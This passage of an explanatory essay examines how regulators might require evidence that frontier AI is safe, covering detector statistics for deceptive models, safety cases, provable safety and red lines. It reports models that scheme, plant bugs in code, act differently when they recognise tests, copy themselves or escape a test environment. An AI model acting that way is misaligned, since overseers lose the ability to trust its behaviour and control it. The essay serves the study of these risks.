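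A failure rate per use is also different from the probability of a catastrophe. A model used 10 million times a day that failed once in every 100,000 uses would fail 100 times a day, which might be tolerable if the failures were bad restaurant recommendations. But if the regulator wanted less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of any catastrophe across a billion uses, the failure rate per use would have to be below 1 in 100 trillion. Showing this by testing alone would take about 300 trillion trials. Nobody can run that many, so the developer would need another argument, based on how the model works or on safeguards that would contain a failure.

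### What the 100-model test would show

Evidence from internals can be put through a similar calculation. Suppose that 10 of the 100 models are deceptive, and that the developer's detector is wrong 5% of the time in each direction. On average, it would sort the models like this:

| | Cleared | Flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive models | 0.5 | 9.5 | 10 |
| Honest models | 85.5 | 4.5 | 90 |
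| All models | 86 | 14 | 100 |

A cleared model has about a 0.6% chance (0.5 in 86) of being deceptive, down from 10% before the test. But about a third of the flagged models are honest, so a company whose model was flagged would have reasonable grounds to contest the result.

The answer also depends on how common deceptive models are. If half of the 100 were deceptive, a cleared model would have a 5% chance of being deceptive. The testers know the share because they built the models, but nobody knows it for models produced by ordinary commercial training.

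The 0.6% is the chance that a cleared model is deceptive, so it can't be compared directly with a limit of 1 in 100,000 on the chance that a model causes a catastrophe. A deceptive model would still need an opportunity to do great harm, and would have to take it and get past the developer's safeguards. If 1 in 1,000 deceptive models did so, the risk from a cleared model would be about 6 in a million, which is within the limit. If 1 in 100 did, the risk would be nearly six times the limit. A regulator would need separate evidence to choose between these figures, and would also have to add the risk that an honest model causes a catastrophe by mistake or through misuse.

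The 5% error rate would be hard to establish. If a detector caught all ten deceptive models in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Showing a miss rate below 5% would require testing 59 deceptive models and catching them all. To lower its estimate of the probability that a model is deceptive from 10% to below 1 in 100,000, a developer would need to test the detector on about 35,000 deceptive models without a miss. Even then, the result would cover only the kinds of deception the testers knew how to create.

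### The dispute over the burden of proof

Wasil had argued for affirmative safety in blog posts before the paper came out. He objected to what he saw as a habit among model testers of assuming a model was safe if they could not show it was dangerous. He wanted developers to make the case for safety, much as drug companies must, and a government or government-approved body to review it. One criterion he suggested was interpretability good enough to explain a model's decision-making fully or almost fully.

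A commenter replied that this was effectively a ban on AI development. Demanding proof of safety makes sense when people know that some designs are safe and want to stop builders from using the others. The commenter thought that nobody knew this about AI, or even knew what a proof would look like. Officials unwilling to enforce a ban would probably accept a substitute. This might be a 6,000-page document that only companies with large compliance departments could produce, or a proof of something narrow, such as that the model never outputs a racial slur.

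Another commenter supported the idea but expected much less of it. He preferred the name "burden of evidence" and thought that in practice a company would report how much it had spent on red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke failures) and that it had found no problems. Companies could meet that standard without understanding their models any better.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would probably need a detailed understanding of a model's internals to make an "affirmative case" for models at a higher risk level in its safety policy. Wasil welcomed the statement but warned that a company could make a weak affirmative case by declaring a model safe because red-teamers had failed to break it with existing techniques, and then build one ten times larger.

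He denied that moving the burden of proof amounted to a ban, arguing that regulators could be flexible about evidence and might accept a good argument about the training procedure in place of behavioural tests. But he also wrote that society should err on the side of caution until companies could prove their models safe, and that this might require a long pause in frontier development. His reply therefore leaves much of the objection unanswered. The rule would act as a ban if developers could not produce the required evidence, and the paper's account of the science in 2024 suggests that they could not have met a limit of 1 in 100,000 for loss of control.

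Another objection was that strict rules might hold back a responsible developer while a less responsible one went ahead. A law that applied to all developers would address this within one country, but not competition from abroad. Commenters also disagreed about whether drug regulation was a good model to cite, since critics often accuse drug regulators of withholding useful medicines.

### Evidence from internals in safety cases since 2025

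No regulator has adopted the scheme as Wasil and colleagues described it, but some developers have begun writing their own safety arguments, usually as safety cases. UK AISI borrows the UK Ministry of Defence's definition of a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. These documents still rely mainly on behavioural evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) surveys the literature and lists six core references for mechanistic evidence, which explains behaviour through a model's internals, and more than 20 for behavioural evidence.

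Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro was meant to hold regardless of the model's goals. It covered scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that the developer does not intend. DeepMind argued that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it was as stealthy as the most skilled humans and sufficiently aware of its own situation. It then used behavioural tests as evidence that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities.

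Six outside reviewers spent about four months of combined working time on the argument. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), they object that DeepMind never defined "severe harm", so they had to supply their own definition. They also doubt that severe harm requires stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without any concealment. The reviewers found no adequate justification for how long the case would remain valid. This matters because developers are actively trying to improve some of the abilities whose absence made the model safe. An argument from inability needs no evidence from internals, but it stops working once the model improves enough.

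Anthropic had planned to combine an argument of this kind with two others: that the model would not try to cause a catastrophe, and that the company would catch it if it did. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) explains why none of the three was strong enough alone. Without monitoring, current models could already do considerable harm. Audits could not rule out rare lapses by a normally well-behaved model, and no frontier developer had all the monitoring infrastructure it would need.

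The resulting document on Claude Opus 4 was about 60 pages long. It covered nine routes to catastrophic harm, such as a model stealing its own weights, and used dozens of smaller claims to argue that each was unlikely. Anthropic called it a "risk report" rather than a safety case because other industries expect safety cases to be more rigorous, with methods grounded in decades of failure statistics. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, 2026) likewise argues that AI developers should learn more from established safety assurance. The report did not use interpretability, but Bowman says writing it showed how a method the company had neglected could make part of the argument much stronger.

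Anthropic's later reports do include evidence from model internals. According to METR, the February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 drew on interpretability investigations alongside simulated scenarios, monitoring and outside tests. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April for Claude Mythos Preview, is clearer about how much weight this evidence carries. It describes the company's interpretability work on recent models as "limited" but still reassuring.

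In the April report, Anthropic used internals most directly to address the worry that Mythos Preview behaved well only because it recognised tests. Researchers suppressed the internal patterns associated with recognising a test and measured the model's behaviour again. The model became modestly more willing to cooperate with harmful instructions and misuse, while deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. This is some evidence against the worry, but Anthropic had no direct evidence that the method would reliably expose a model that was pretending. Anthropic did not use the method in its most realistic tests and relied mainly on observing the model in real work inside the company.

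Anthropic's audits of deliberately misaligned models resemble the 100-model test on a very small scale. They succeeded in the earlier exercises, but in the latest one described in the April report, the audit missed a model that put bugs into code only after working through several sessions with the same external memory file. Anthropic's monitoring of models in use did detect the behaviour. These few exercises fall far short of the 59 consecutive successes in the calculation above.

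Anthropic's August 2026 report defines misalignment in terms of model internals. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company counts a computation as misaligned if it could affect the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would object. Anthropic notes in the definition that such understanding might take "powerful interpretability tools that may not currently exist". For now, the report's argument depends heavily on the claim that current models are bad at hiding what they do, and Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one were wrong.

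Most of the evidence for that claim comes from tests, which a model good at hiding could deliberately fail. Mowshowitz thinks the tool that turns activations into text provides "some reassurance" on this point. He is less confident that Anthropic would notice misbehaviour, because the company overlooked 141,006 cases in which a model had unintended internet access during an evaluation, and found them only in a later review.

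All these reports express their conclusions in words rather than numbers. Anthropic rated the risk from Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". Its rating for misalignment rose from "very low" to "low" in August, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A reader cannot tell whether "very low" means 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, so nobody could check these ratings against the limits that Wasil and colleagues suggested. Outsiders can still challenge the reasoning. METR reviewed another part of Anthropic's February 2026 reporting and found inadequate support for the conclusion that automated research posed a very low risk of catastrophe.

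*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield et al., 2026) proposes testing a different kind of understanding, that of the person who decides to deploy a model. Companies can now use AI to write a coherent safety case that nobody there has properly grasped. The decision-maker would therefore have to explain the system and the safety argument, make predictions from them, respond to challenges, and list what they do not understand and say whether it matters. The researchers drew up such tests for a fictional robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent, but nobody has yet taken them.

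Examining an executive in this way would be much easier than testing a model's internals, because the examiner can ask follow-up questions. It would also make it harder for the executive to sign a document without understanding it. But the executive could still describe the evidence accurately, admit that nobody knows how the model produces its answers, and argue that the safeguards are good enough.

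## Provable safety

Nobody could run enough tests to show that a model would almost never cause a catastrophe, but a mathematical proof can cover every input. Since 2023, some researchers have proposed allowing powerful AI systems to run only with a proof that they meet a safety requirement. One proposal depends heavily on working out what a neural network has learned. Another applies the proof to the system surrounding the network and does not require anyone to understand the network itself.

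### Turning a network into provable code

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro propose using neural networks to discover how to do things, but generally not to run powerful systems. They argue that a network's great advantage is in learning, because training can improve it through many small adjustments to its weights, whereas nobody can search through all possible computer programs for a good one. Once a network has found a good method, ordinary software could carry it out just as efficiently.

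The plan has four steps. First, an AI system learns a task. Second, people write a specification with help from AI, stating precisely what the finished program must and must not do. Third, AI produces a program for the task, either by writing the code directly or by using interpretability tools to extract the method from the trained network. Fourth, AI searches for a proof that the program meets the specification, and a small, trusted program checks the proof.

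Tegmark described a toy example in a talk, *Provably Safe AI*. A network had learned to add numbers, and an automated tool extracted its method as Python code. The researchers then used Dafny, a language for writing verified programs, to prove that the code adds any numbers correctly, including numbers not in the training data.

Extraction takes far more understanding of a model's internals than labelling a few features, because the extracted program has to reproduce the model's whole method. It may also fail for skills that nobody can put into words. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) points out that a physicist could program a method for steering a rocket, but not the method she uses to recognise her mother. Many of the skills that make language models useful may be similarly hard to put into words.

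However, people would need to understand only the specification and the checker, not the proof. The checker can be very short, and Tegmark and Omohundro cite one that is 300 lines long. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann adds in *Prediction* (2025) that it does not matter if a language model writes nonsense in a proof, because the checker will reject it and the model can try again.

Finding a proof is much harder than checking one. If a proof consisted of 40 yes-or-no choices, there would be about a trillion candidates to search. If the problem split into two independent halves of 20 choices each, there would be only about two million. Programmers usually write code as separate functions, which allows this kind of split, but a neural network whose parts all affect one another may not allow it.

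Tegmark and Omohundro would enforce the scheme through powerful chips that run a program only if it comes with a proof that it meets standards society has agreed on. They compare this to drug approval, and Tegmark said in his talk that artificial general intelligence without at least quantitative safety bounds should be illegal.

Some proponents of provable safety also argue that nothing short of proof would be enough. A computer has a finite number of states, so if no proof of a safety property exists, there must be some way to violate it, and a hostile AI might find it. This is correct in principle for a property of the computer itself. But the shortest proof might be far too long for anyone to find, so a regulator that insisted on proof would have to reject some safe systems.

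### Putting the proof around the network

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out a broader family of methods. Tegmark and Omohundro were among the 17 authors, as was the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who has also called for developers to prove that their systems comply with red lines. A system in this family has a safety guarantee that rests on three components. For a self-driving car, they might look like this:

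| Component | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety specification | Defines which effects are acceptable | The chance of hitting a pedestrian stays below a set limit |
| World model | Predicts what would happen after each action | Equations for braking, road surfaces and how people move |
| Verifier | Shows that the system meets the specification, if the world model is right | A proof, or a reliable upper limit on the chance of failure |

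The guarantee can hold even if nobody can interpret the network that drives the car, because the verifier may check each proposed action before the car carries it out. People instead need to understand the world model, which should be open to audit. Understanding the world model may be much easier. The rules of chess, for example, fit on a page, while a program that plays chess well is far more complicated. Dalrymple and colleagues also consider extracting a readable strategy from the network and proving its safety directly. They expect that this will often be harder, but say that only experience in each field can settle the question.

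"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks verifiers from 0 to 10 by the strength of the guarantee they provide. Automated testing that examines a network's internal states and searches for inputs that change them reaches only level 5. Strong guarantees start at level 8, where the developer can calculate how much of the space of possible inputs the tests have not covered. By this standard, inspecting a model's internals is useful but falls well short of providing a strong guarantee.

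Dalrymple and colleagues would require developers to produce such guarantees once a system passed some threshold of risk or capability. A model bill from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, lists mathematical proof as a criterion for a permit. A developer with a sound guarantee could comply without being able to explain its model. A legislature that wanted explanations for other reasons, such as accident investigations, would have to require them separately.

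### A dose limit and a weapon

A very small network shows how such a proof works. Suppose a medical pump uses a network to set its dose from two sensor readings, *a* and *b*, each between 0 and 1. The network has two neurons, one computing 2*a* − *b* and the other *a* + *b* − 1, and each outputs zero if its result is negative. The dose is the sum of the two outputs. The specification is that the dose never exceeds 3 units.

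The value of 2*a* − *b* cannot exceed 2, because *a* is at most 1 and *b* is at least 0. Likewise, *a* + *b* − 1 cannot exceed 1. The dose therefore cannot exceed 3 for any of the infinitely many possible pairs of readings. The proof uses the network's weights, but nobody has to know what either neuron represents.

This quick argument cannot prove a stricter limit of 2.5, because it assumes that both neurons reach their maximum together. They never do, since one needs *b* to be 0 and the other needs it to be 1. A finer proof takes each combination of active neurons separately:

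| Active neurons | Dose | Largest dose |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 3*a* − 1 | 2 |
| First only | 2*a* − *b* | 2 |
| Second only | *a* + *b* − 1 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

The dose never exceeds 2, so the stricter limit holds as well. But each additional neuron can double the number of cases. A network with 300 neurons could have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Verification tools can rule out many cases at once, but language models have far more than 300 neurons.

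Even for the pump, the proof does not show that 2 units is a safe dose for a child or that the sensors work. Someone has to supply those claims about the world.

Now suppose that a regulator wants proof that a chatbot will not help anyone build a weapon. The size of the network is only part of the difficulty, because the regulator first has to turn this sentence into mathematics. Each obvious attempt has a serious flaw:

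| Possible specification | What a proof would take | What would go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No answer contains a phrase from a banned list | A simple filter after the model | Paraphrases and translations would pass, while a toxicology lecture might not |
| A trained classifier rates every answer harmless | A filter that blocks everything else | The guarantee would inherit every mistake of the classifier |
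| No answer raises anyone's chance of building a weapon above a set limit | A model of every possible reader and what each already knows | Nobody has such a model |
| The model never gives an answer it believes would help | A reliable way to read the model's beliefs | Nobody has one for a frontier model |

The first two specifications are easy to satisfy because they are only proxies for the real aim. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy that usually tracks harm can stop tracking it once a capable system optimises against it. Users can also exploit the difference, for example by splitting a dangerous project into questions that each look innocent. The last specification requires understanding the model's internals, which the proof was supposed to make unnecessary.

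Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that efforts to specify correct behaviour face fundamental limits, not just practical ones. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that specification is a serious problem, but reply that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the system should do. They expect AI to help by proposing specifications and finding cases where two of them conflict.

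Tegmark and Omohundro answer the objection differently. They say work can start without a definition of "Don't harm humans", because requirements that are easy to state, such as that nobody can log in to a computer without valid credentials, could already bring large gains. This is a good reason to fund the research, but such proofs would protect the systems around a chatbot without showing what the chatbot itself would say.

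### The dispute over modelling the world

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* critiques both papers in detail. His central objection is that people can prove things about symbols but not about physical objects. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers had used formal verification to show that bugs in its software would not cause a failure, but they had not proved that the landing would succeed. By Dickson's figures, about half of Mars missions have failed and software accounts for about a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would lower the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

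Biology is much harder to model than a landing. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that an AI system could verify that the risk from making a given DNA sequence stays below a set limit. Dickson replies that precisely predicting a new virus's effects on a person would require a full simulation of the virus and the body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The data needed for a full simulation would also be missing. Google researchers needed several years and 1.4 petabytes of storage to map about a millionth of a human brain.

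One commenter called this unfair, because the papers also propose narrower guarantees, such as a DNA synthesiser that cannot make certain known pathogens. This guarantee requires a list of those pathogens and a secure machine, not a simulated body. But it would not stop someone from making a dangerous sequence missing from the list, and new pathogens are a large part of what people fear from AI.

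Omohundro replied in the comments on Dickson's post that physicists already have a complete formal account of the laws behind everyday life, and that engineers have sound models built on it. Others disputed how much this helps. One commenter argued that engineers rarely derive their models from fundamental physics, and instead make different approximations for each problem, measure what they cannot calculate, and add generous safety margins.

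Dalrymple and colleagues reply, more persuasively, that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a proven system should stay safe for *n* steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This guarantee can weaken quickly. If ε is one in a million and each step lasts a second, the guaranteed chance of safety falls to about 35% after 12 days. To keep the risk below 1 in 100,000 over the same period, ε would have to be about 1 in 100 billion. This is one reason Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving systems for limited periods, monitoring whether the world model still fits, and keeping a simpler backup system ready to take over.

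They also argue that any AI able to carry out a complicated plan against humanity would need an accurate world model, so such a model must be possible. But the AI's knowledge might be spread through its weights in a form that nobody can audit, and the scheme needs a world model that people can check.

The problem of unintended effects also arises outside biology. A commenter on Dickson's post gave the example of proving that a program will never run two motors in opposite directions at once, which is feasible. Proving that it will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database is much harder, because the proof would have to cover every system the program might contact. Omohundro proposed designing those other systems so that people can verify them too. He said he aimed to make infrastructure safe against attacks by AI, and accepted that the risk would be highest before this was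 finished.

Dickson's last objection is that someone who receives a proof about a chatbot has no simple way to tell whether the company is running that chatbot or a different one. He expects that checking would require continuous inspections, with access to hardware and source code that companies would probably refuse to give. A regulator that issued permits based on proofs would therefore need to inspect companies' systems as well as check the proofs.

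### Proofs written by AI in 2026

Both sides expected AI to become better at writing proofs. In his reply to Dickson, Omohundro reported that several experts thought AI would reach the level of a human PhD by 2026. On 4 September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude worked largely autonomously for 11 days, writing 13 million lines in the proof language Lean and proving 29,500 intermediate theorems. Mathematicians had known a proof since 1995, and a community effort to make it checkable by computer had been under way since 2024.

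The theorem takes one line to state. A reader who trusts Lean can check that line and ignore the other 13 million lines, which is the division of labour Tegmark and Omohundro had in mind.

Claude has done similar work on real software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of compiled code in 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The work started from fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library many automatically generated inputs to see whether any cause a crash. A fuzz test can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, whereas Claude's proofs cover all of them up to a size limit.

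According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs address whether programs exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. They cover 239 entry points and inputs under 64 megabytes, and they apply to a mathematical model of one type of processor and operating system. A library could return a wrong answer and still pass. The absence of crashes is also an unusually convenient specification, because it means nearly the same thing for every program and doesn't depend on what each library is for.

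These results largely answer the objection that proofs take too much expert labour to be practical for ordinary software. They do much less to answer Dickson's other objections. He had accepted that AI would help with theorem proving, but doubted that it would soon help enough with modelling the world or writing specifications.

### What this changes for neural networks

A language model runs on ordinary software that multiplies and adds its weights and activations. AI could perhaps now prove that this software never crashes, but such a proof would not show whether the model gives dangerous advice. A helpful model and a deceptive one of the same design run on the same software and differ only in their weights.

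Better proof writing could help Tegmark and Omohundro's plan most where AI writes a new program directly, because nobody then has to extract one from a network. Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic welcomes verified software in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, but says it is no substitute for work on AI safety. He thinks a plan to build verified software instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive. Using interpretability to extract a program from a network has advanced less. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both turned from fully reverse-engineering their models to more immediate uses of interpretability, and a partial explanation of a model does not provide a program to verify.

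Researchers can prove useful properties of some networks without extracting a program. Nora Ammann directs Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Her 2026 thesis for the programme, *Safeguarded AI*, gives the example of a network that controls a power grid. It may be too hard to prove directly that the network keeps the grid stable, but AI could look for a "neural certificate", a learned function that gives each state of the grid a number, like the height of a ball rolling in a bowl. If the number falls at every step, the grid must settle. Such a function is hard to find but much easier to check.

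The method suits a power grid because engineers can describe the grid's state with physical quantities and write equations for how those quantities change. They have no comparable equations for what a reader will do with a chatbot's answer. Ammann also notes that as AI takes over the proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to understand and audit.

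### ARIA's change of direction

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme is a large public test of these ideas, with £59 million in funding. Innovate UK's *Safeguarded AI* (2024) described its original aim as building a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. ARIA hoped for guarantees like those people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation. It also wanted to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through such gatekeepers. That consensus would have been close to an international rule requiring proof.

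The programme has since moved away from that aim. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), David Dalrymple, then its director, explained why he had cancelled a planned competition to select a team to develop specialised AI for the gatekeeper. Frontier models were improving faster than he had expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to tools for modelling and proof. By May 2026, Ammann considered a timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely, and the programme turned to making society more resilient.

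ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page gives the further reason that the programme had assumed dangerous general-purpose models might not become openly available, an assumption ARIA now considers false. A gatekeeper protects people only from the models that run behind it, and anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model without one. Tegmark and Omohundro would address this with chips that cannot run unproved programs, but governments would also have to deal with the many powerful chips already in use.

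The programme is due to end in 2027 and now concentrates on cybersecurity. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects to find out whether AI can help prove the security of widely used software and hardware, including code on millions of Android devices. Some of the programme's theoretical work still concerns AI systems themselves. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists active research on certifying AI agents and on a logic for verified machine learning, but a project on verifying neural networks has closed.

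At least one of the cybersecurity projects concerns the containment of AI agents. A proof that an agent could not leave its test environment would have been relevant to the escape at OpenAI in July 2026, and producing it would not have required understanding the agent. But the guarantee would apply only if staff set up the environment exactly as the proof assumed.

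## Red lines and moratoria

Nobody can yet prove that a chatbot is safe in general, but a government could ask for evidence that the model will never do a few particular things, such as copying itself to other computers. Researchers call these limits red lines. A moratorium is much broader because it stops everyone from building a whole class of models until some condition is met. The main proposals differ in what evidence they require, and few require developers to understand the model.

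### Russell's case against pleading ignorance

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard AI textbook, made this argument to the US Senate twice in 2023. In July, in *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023), he pointed out that providers of nuclear plants, aircraft, medicines and sandwiches have to show that their products meet safety criteria before selling them. "If that's not possible, so be it," he wrote. He also told the senators that the internals of large language models were largely impossible to understand, so he knew developers might have little to show.

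Russell thinks this ignorance counts against the developer. Stellar Moments, a website, summarises a talk in which he imagined an aviation industry that bred giant birds instead of building aeroplanes. When the regulator asks for safety guarantees, the companies reply that they can't give any because they don't know how the birds work, and that the birds keep eating the passengers. In The Verge's *A ‘global call for AI red lines’ sounds the alarm*, Russell answers that companies that say they cannot comply with red lines can hold off building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at everything relevant, until they know how to make it safe.

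In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (December 2023), Russell conceded that "safe" was too vague a requirement, but said regulators could at least demand proof that a system would not cross certain lines, such as replicating itself, breaking into other computers, revealing classified information or defaming real people. A system that crossed a line would have to come off the market immediately, and Fortune (2023) reports that he also suggested fining the developer 10% of its annual revenue. The removal order would apply to every copy of an open-source model, so each copy would have to register itself and contain code that let the regulator shut it down.

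Only the proof before release could require understanding the model, because an official who finds a model copying itself can order it off the market without knowing why it did so.

Russell's example of such a proof comes from nuclear safety. He gave it in an article that Semantic Structure's *Red Lines* (2025) reproduces at length with a hostile commentary. Nuclear operators analyse which combinations of failures could damage a reactor's core, and calculate how long the plant can be expected to run before that happens. The regulator can then question their assumptions, such as the assumption that two tubes made by the same company fail independently.

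Suppose that a reactor core is in danger only if two tubes both fail, and that each tube has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a year. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1 in a million. If 5% of each tube's failures come from a manufacturing flaw that breaks both together, the chance is about 1 in 20,000, or 50 times as high. The regulator can find a mistaken assumption of independence because engineers know what the parts are and how each can fail, but nobody has a comparable list of parts and failures for a language model.

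Russell's rule is therefore hard to satisfy without understanding the model, but it does not require that understanding. A developer who found another convincing proof, perhaps based on a locked-down server, would comply. Russell expected red lines to be most useful when a simple filter on the model's outputs could not enforce them, because such lines would push developers towards systems they can predict. He also accepted that a system could stay within every red line and still do harm.

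In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei called for slower progress in AI capabilities to give safety work time to catch up. By September 2026, Russell had replied in the Guardian that a new model, like a new aircraft, should need a certificate before launch, however long the tests take, according to InternetUA's *Не сповільнювати, а сертифікувати* (2026). He put the acceptable risk of losing control of superintelligent systems at about 1 in 100 million a year.

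No track record could establish that figure, because even a hundred years without a loss of control would show, with 95% confidence, only that the risk was below about 3% a year.

### The international statements

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists agreed on five red lines for AI at a Beijing meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Under their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Nor should any system unduly increase its own power, substantially help people to design weapons of mass destruction, or carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own. The fifth line forbids systems that can consistently mislead their designers or regulators about whether they would cross the other four.

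The red line on deception comes closest to requiring developers to understand model internals, since the outputs they would otherwise rely on may themselves be deceptive. Developers must show that their systems will not cross the red lines, but the scientists would accept rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs as evidence, so a developer with good enough tests would never have to examine the model's internals.

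Later IDAIS meetings refined the demand. In Venice in September 2024, the scientists asked that developers present a high-confidence safety case before deploying models above set capability thresholds. In Shanghai in July 2025, they said that red lines should account for both what a system can do and what it tends to do. Neither statement requires developers to explain how a model works before releasing it.

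The Global Call for AI Red Lines was launched at the United Nations in September 2025 and now has more than 300 signatories. They want governments to reach an international agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines" and to have it operating, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. They also want all providers of advanced AI to be held to the same thresholds.

The Call does not define the red lines. Its organisers offer examples but leave the definitions to talks between scientists and diplomats. One would forbid developing any system that people could not immediately shut down if they lost control of it. This rule requires control, and a developer could try to meet it with a reliable off switch. The organisers also suggest that national regulators license and audit advanced systems. Fast Company South Africa's *The time for AI self-regulation is over* (2025) describes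 the intended proof as technical testing and independent verification, which could be entirely behavioural.

### What would prove that a model won't copy itself?

All three lists include self-replication. Russell's statements to the Senate would forbid a model from copying itself, while IDAIS and the Global Call's example would forbid the ability to do so. A model that could copy itself but never tried would be legal under Russell's wording, but illegal under the other two unless a person had authorised the copying.

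Evaluators could test for self-replication without access to internals by putting the model on an isolated network with a copy of its own weights and money to rent servers. They could also train it on the necessary steps, so that it could not easily hide the skill. If it still failed, the developer would have good evidence that it could not replicate itself. That evidence will become harder to produce. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, a lead organiser of the Global Call, told a critic that research had shown self-replication was possible in principle, but that systems at the time could not do it at full scale on the internet. In July 2026, the agents at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into another company's systems, two of the harder steps in self-replication.

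Evaluators can test a model's inclination to copy itself by giving it chances to do so and watching what it does. If it ignores 300 realistic and independent chances, they can say with 95% confidence that it would take fewer than 1% of such chances. But the model may recognise the chances as tests and adjust its behaviour. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, described this problem in a November 2026 lecture, according to Gibbs's *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (2026).

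A developer could also show, with little study of the model itself, that the weights cannot leave the data centre. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. If the data centre's connection allowed only one gigabyte out a day, sending a full copy would take about 2.7 years. Inspectors could check this limit without knowing anything about how the model works internally. But the limit would have no effect once the developer published the weights. It would also fail if the model trained a similar system elsewhere, which IDAIS also counts as replication.

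Access to internals would mainly strengthen the evidence about inclination. Evaluators could suppress the activations associated with recognising a test, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, and offer the 300 chances again. They could also run a version of the 100-model test in which some copies of the model replicate on a secret signal and the developer has to use its tools to identify them.

The most complete evidence would be an explanation of how the model chooses its actions, showing that no input could lead it to copy itself. Nobody can give such an explanation for a frontier model. For now, a developer that keeps its weights private could probably make its best case by citing the limit on outgoing data, which requires no understanding of the model.

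### What would end a moratorium

The Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit, asked Congress in 2023 to provide a means of pausing development of AI more powerful than GPT-4 and to make licences depend on developers proving their systems safe. In October 2025 it published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on developing AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The prohibition would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

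Both conditions concern what people believe about superintelligence. The first would hold if scientists agreed that they could safely contain a system, even if nobody could explain it. Even a system that they understood perfectly would remain illegal if the public objected. The statement does not specify who would measure the consensus or the buy-in, or how much of either would be enough.

Russell told Handelsblatt (2026) that a letter of this kind, almost certainly the same statement, was not meant as a demand for a ban. He said AGI should be allowed only once it is clear how to make it safe, in a way that convinces scientists and that the public broadly accepts. For a company that wants to build superintelligence now, this condition differs little from a ban.

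Four other proposals describe a ban in more detail. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers superintelligence built with current methods likely to cause human extinction, published a draft international agreement in November 2025. *A Narrow Path* (2024) is a plan from ControlAI, a campaign group whose website *Superintelligent AI* still calls for prohibition. PauseAI, a protest movement, has proposed a treaty. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who helped found the Future of Life Institute, set out a plan in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), mainly in Chapter 8.

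| Proposal | What it would forbid | What would end or relax the ban | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Developing superintelligence | Scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public support | Not stated |
| MIRI's draft agreement | Training with more than 10²⁴ operations, and research that advances towards superintelligence | Development can go ahead without catastrophic risks | Member states, led by the US and China |
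| *A Narrow Path* | Developing superintelligence, for about 20 years | Stable international oversight and a mature science of intelligence | Governments, through new international institutions |
| PauseAI | Training the most powerful general-purpose models | People know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control | An international AI safety agency |
| Aguirre | Training with more than 10²⁷ operations, or running a system at more than 10²⁰ a second | An international agreement to raise the cap | Governments jointly |

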